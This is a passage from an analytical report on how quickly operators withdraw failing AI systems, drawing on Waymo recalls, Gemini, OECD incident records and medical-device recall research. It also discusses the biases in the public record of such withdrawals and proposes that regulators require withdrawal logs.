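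Almost by definition, the failures stopped more reliably when an operator removed the whole function. Michigan's nurses received no new false alarms after the hospital turned the alerts off, and Gemini produced no inaccurate images of people while that feature was off. But users also lose the service, as Gemini's did for six months. A reasonable compromise is to start with a broad restriction and narrow it as engineers learn where the fault applies, although Waymo tended to start with narrow restrictions and widen them.

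### What incident databases and recall records show

A systematic answer would need the same set of times recorded for many withdrawals, and no public database seems to have this. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs a monitor that collects news reports about AI incidents and sorts them by industry, type of task and the principles at stake. AI software writes the summaries. OECD's *Google Withdraws AI Image Generator from Google Earth After Misinformation Concerns* (2026) reports that the misuse happened within a day of launch, but this detail is in the summary rather than in a standard field that researchers could compare across cases.

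OECD's *Waymo Suspends Driverless Car Services in Atlanta and Texas* is less helpful because its summary doesn't give the times of the failure, the decision or the stop. It also calls the whole pause precautionary, although Waymo paused service in Atlanta after a car got stuck there. A researcher could use the monitor to find cases but would have to look up the times elsewhere.

Recall records contain exact dates, but treating the filing date as the date of withdrawal can make a company look weeks slower than it was. Waymo filed its flood report 16 days after restricting its cars, its freeway report 24 days after the wider restriction, and its school bus report 23 days after the last car received the hotfix.

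Even the filing dates can be uncertain. Waymo's flood report and NHTSA's reply give different filing dates for the report, and the Miami Herald's *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* gives a third, 30 April. The delay is 16, 11 or 10 days, depending on the source. This doesn't change how long the cars were at risk, because the restriction was already in place.

Research on medical devices has larger samples but a similar limitation. Ren and colleagues found a median of 458 days from authorisation to recall for AI devices, but that interval includes any time the device worked properly. A device that worked for a year and then failed would appear slow to be recalled even if its manufacturer recalled it the day after it failed.

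### What the record leaves out

Companies write most of the chronologies and choose the starting date. Waymo's school bus report begins with an event on 22 September 2025, but FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall* reports that the school district had videos of illegal passes going back to the first week of classes in August. Counting from August, Waymo took at least 60 days to decide on the hotfix instead of 38. The August passes may have had a different cause, since the faulty software reached most cars only in mid-September. That would justify Waymo's starting date for this defect, although an illegal pass is just as dangerous to a child crossing the road whatever its cause.

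The flood report also leaves out an earlier car, and both omissions make the company's response look faster. xAI also supplied the 16-hour figure itself, though X users could see roughly when the posts began and ended.

The record omits failures that nobody has noticed, which makes detection look faster than it is. Suppose 100 faults begin on the same day, and companies notice 60 after a week and the other 40 after two years. A researcher who reviews the record after one year will find 60 cases with an average detection delay of seven days, while the average for all 100 is 296 days. Waiting longer before drawing conclusions reduces this error, but most cases in the table are less than two years old.

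A second gap has the opposite effect, because quick withdrawals often leave no public record. If an automatic rule turns off a new version after ten minutes, when only 1% of users have it, the company has little reason to announce it. The same is true of a robotaxi dispatcher who closes one wet street for an hour. Even the withdrawal described as quiet in *Google quietly discontinues its Earth AI feature a day after its rollout* (Hong, 2026) had been announced by Google on X and was covered by news outlets in several countries.

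The public record therefore consists mostly of failures that lasted long enough to attract attention and have since been discovered. Nobody knows whether it misses more short failures or more undiscovered ones, so the typical withdrawal could be much faster or much slower than the table suggests. Regulators could learn more by requiring operators to log every withdrawal, however brief, and record when the system first failed, when someone recognized the failure, when they decided to withdraw the system, and when it had fully stopped. Operators would have to update the time of the first failure whenever they discovered an earlier one. The logs would still miss faults that nobody has noticed, but they would include the quick withdrawals.
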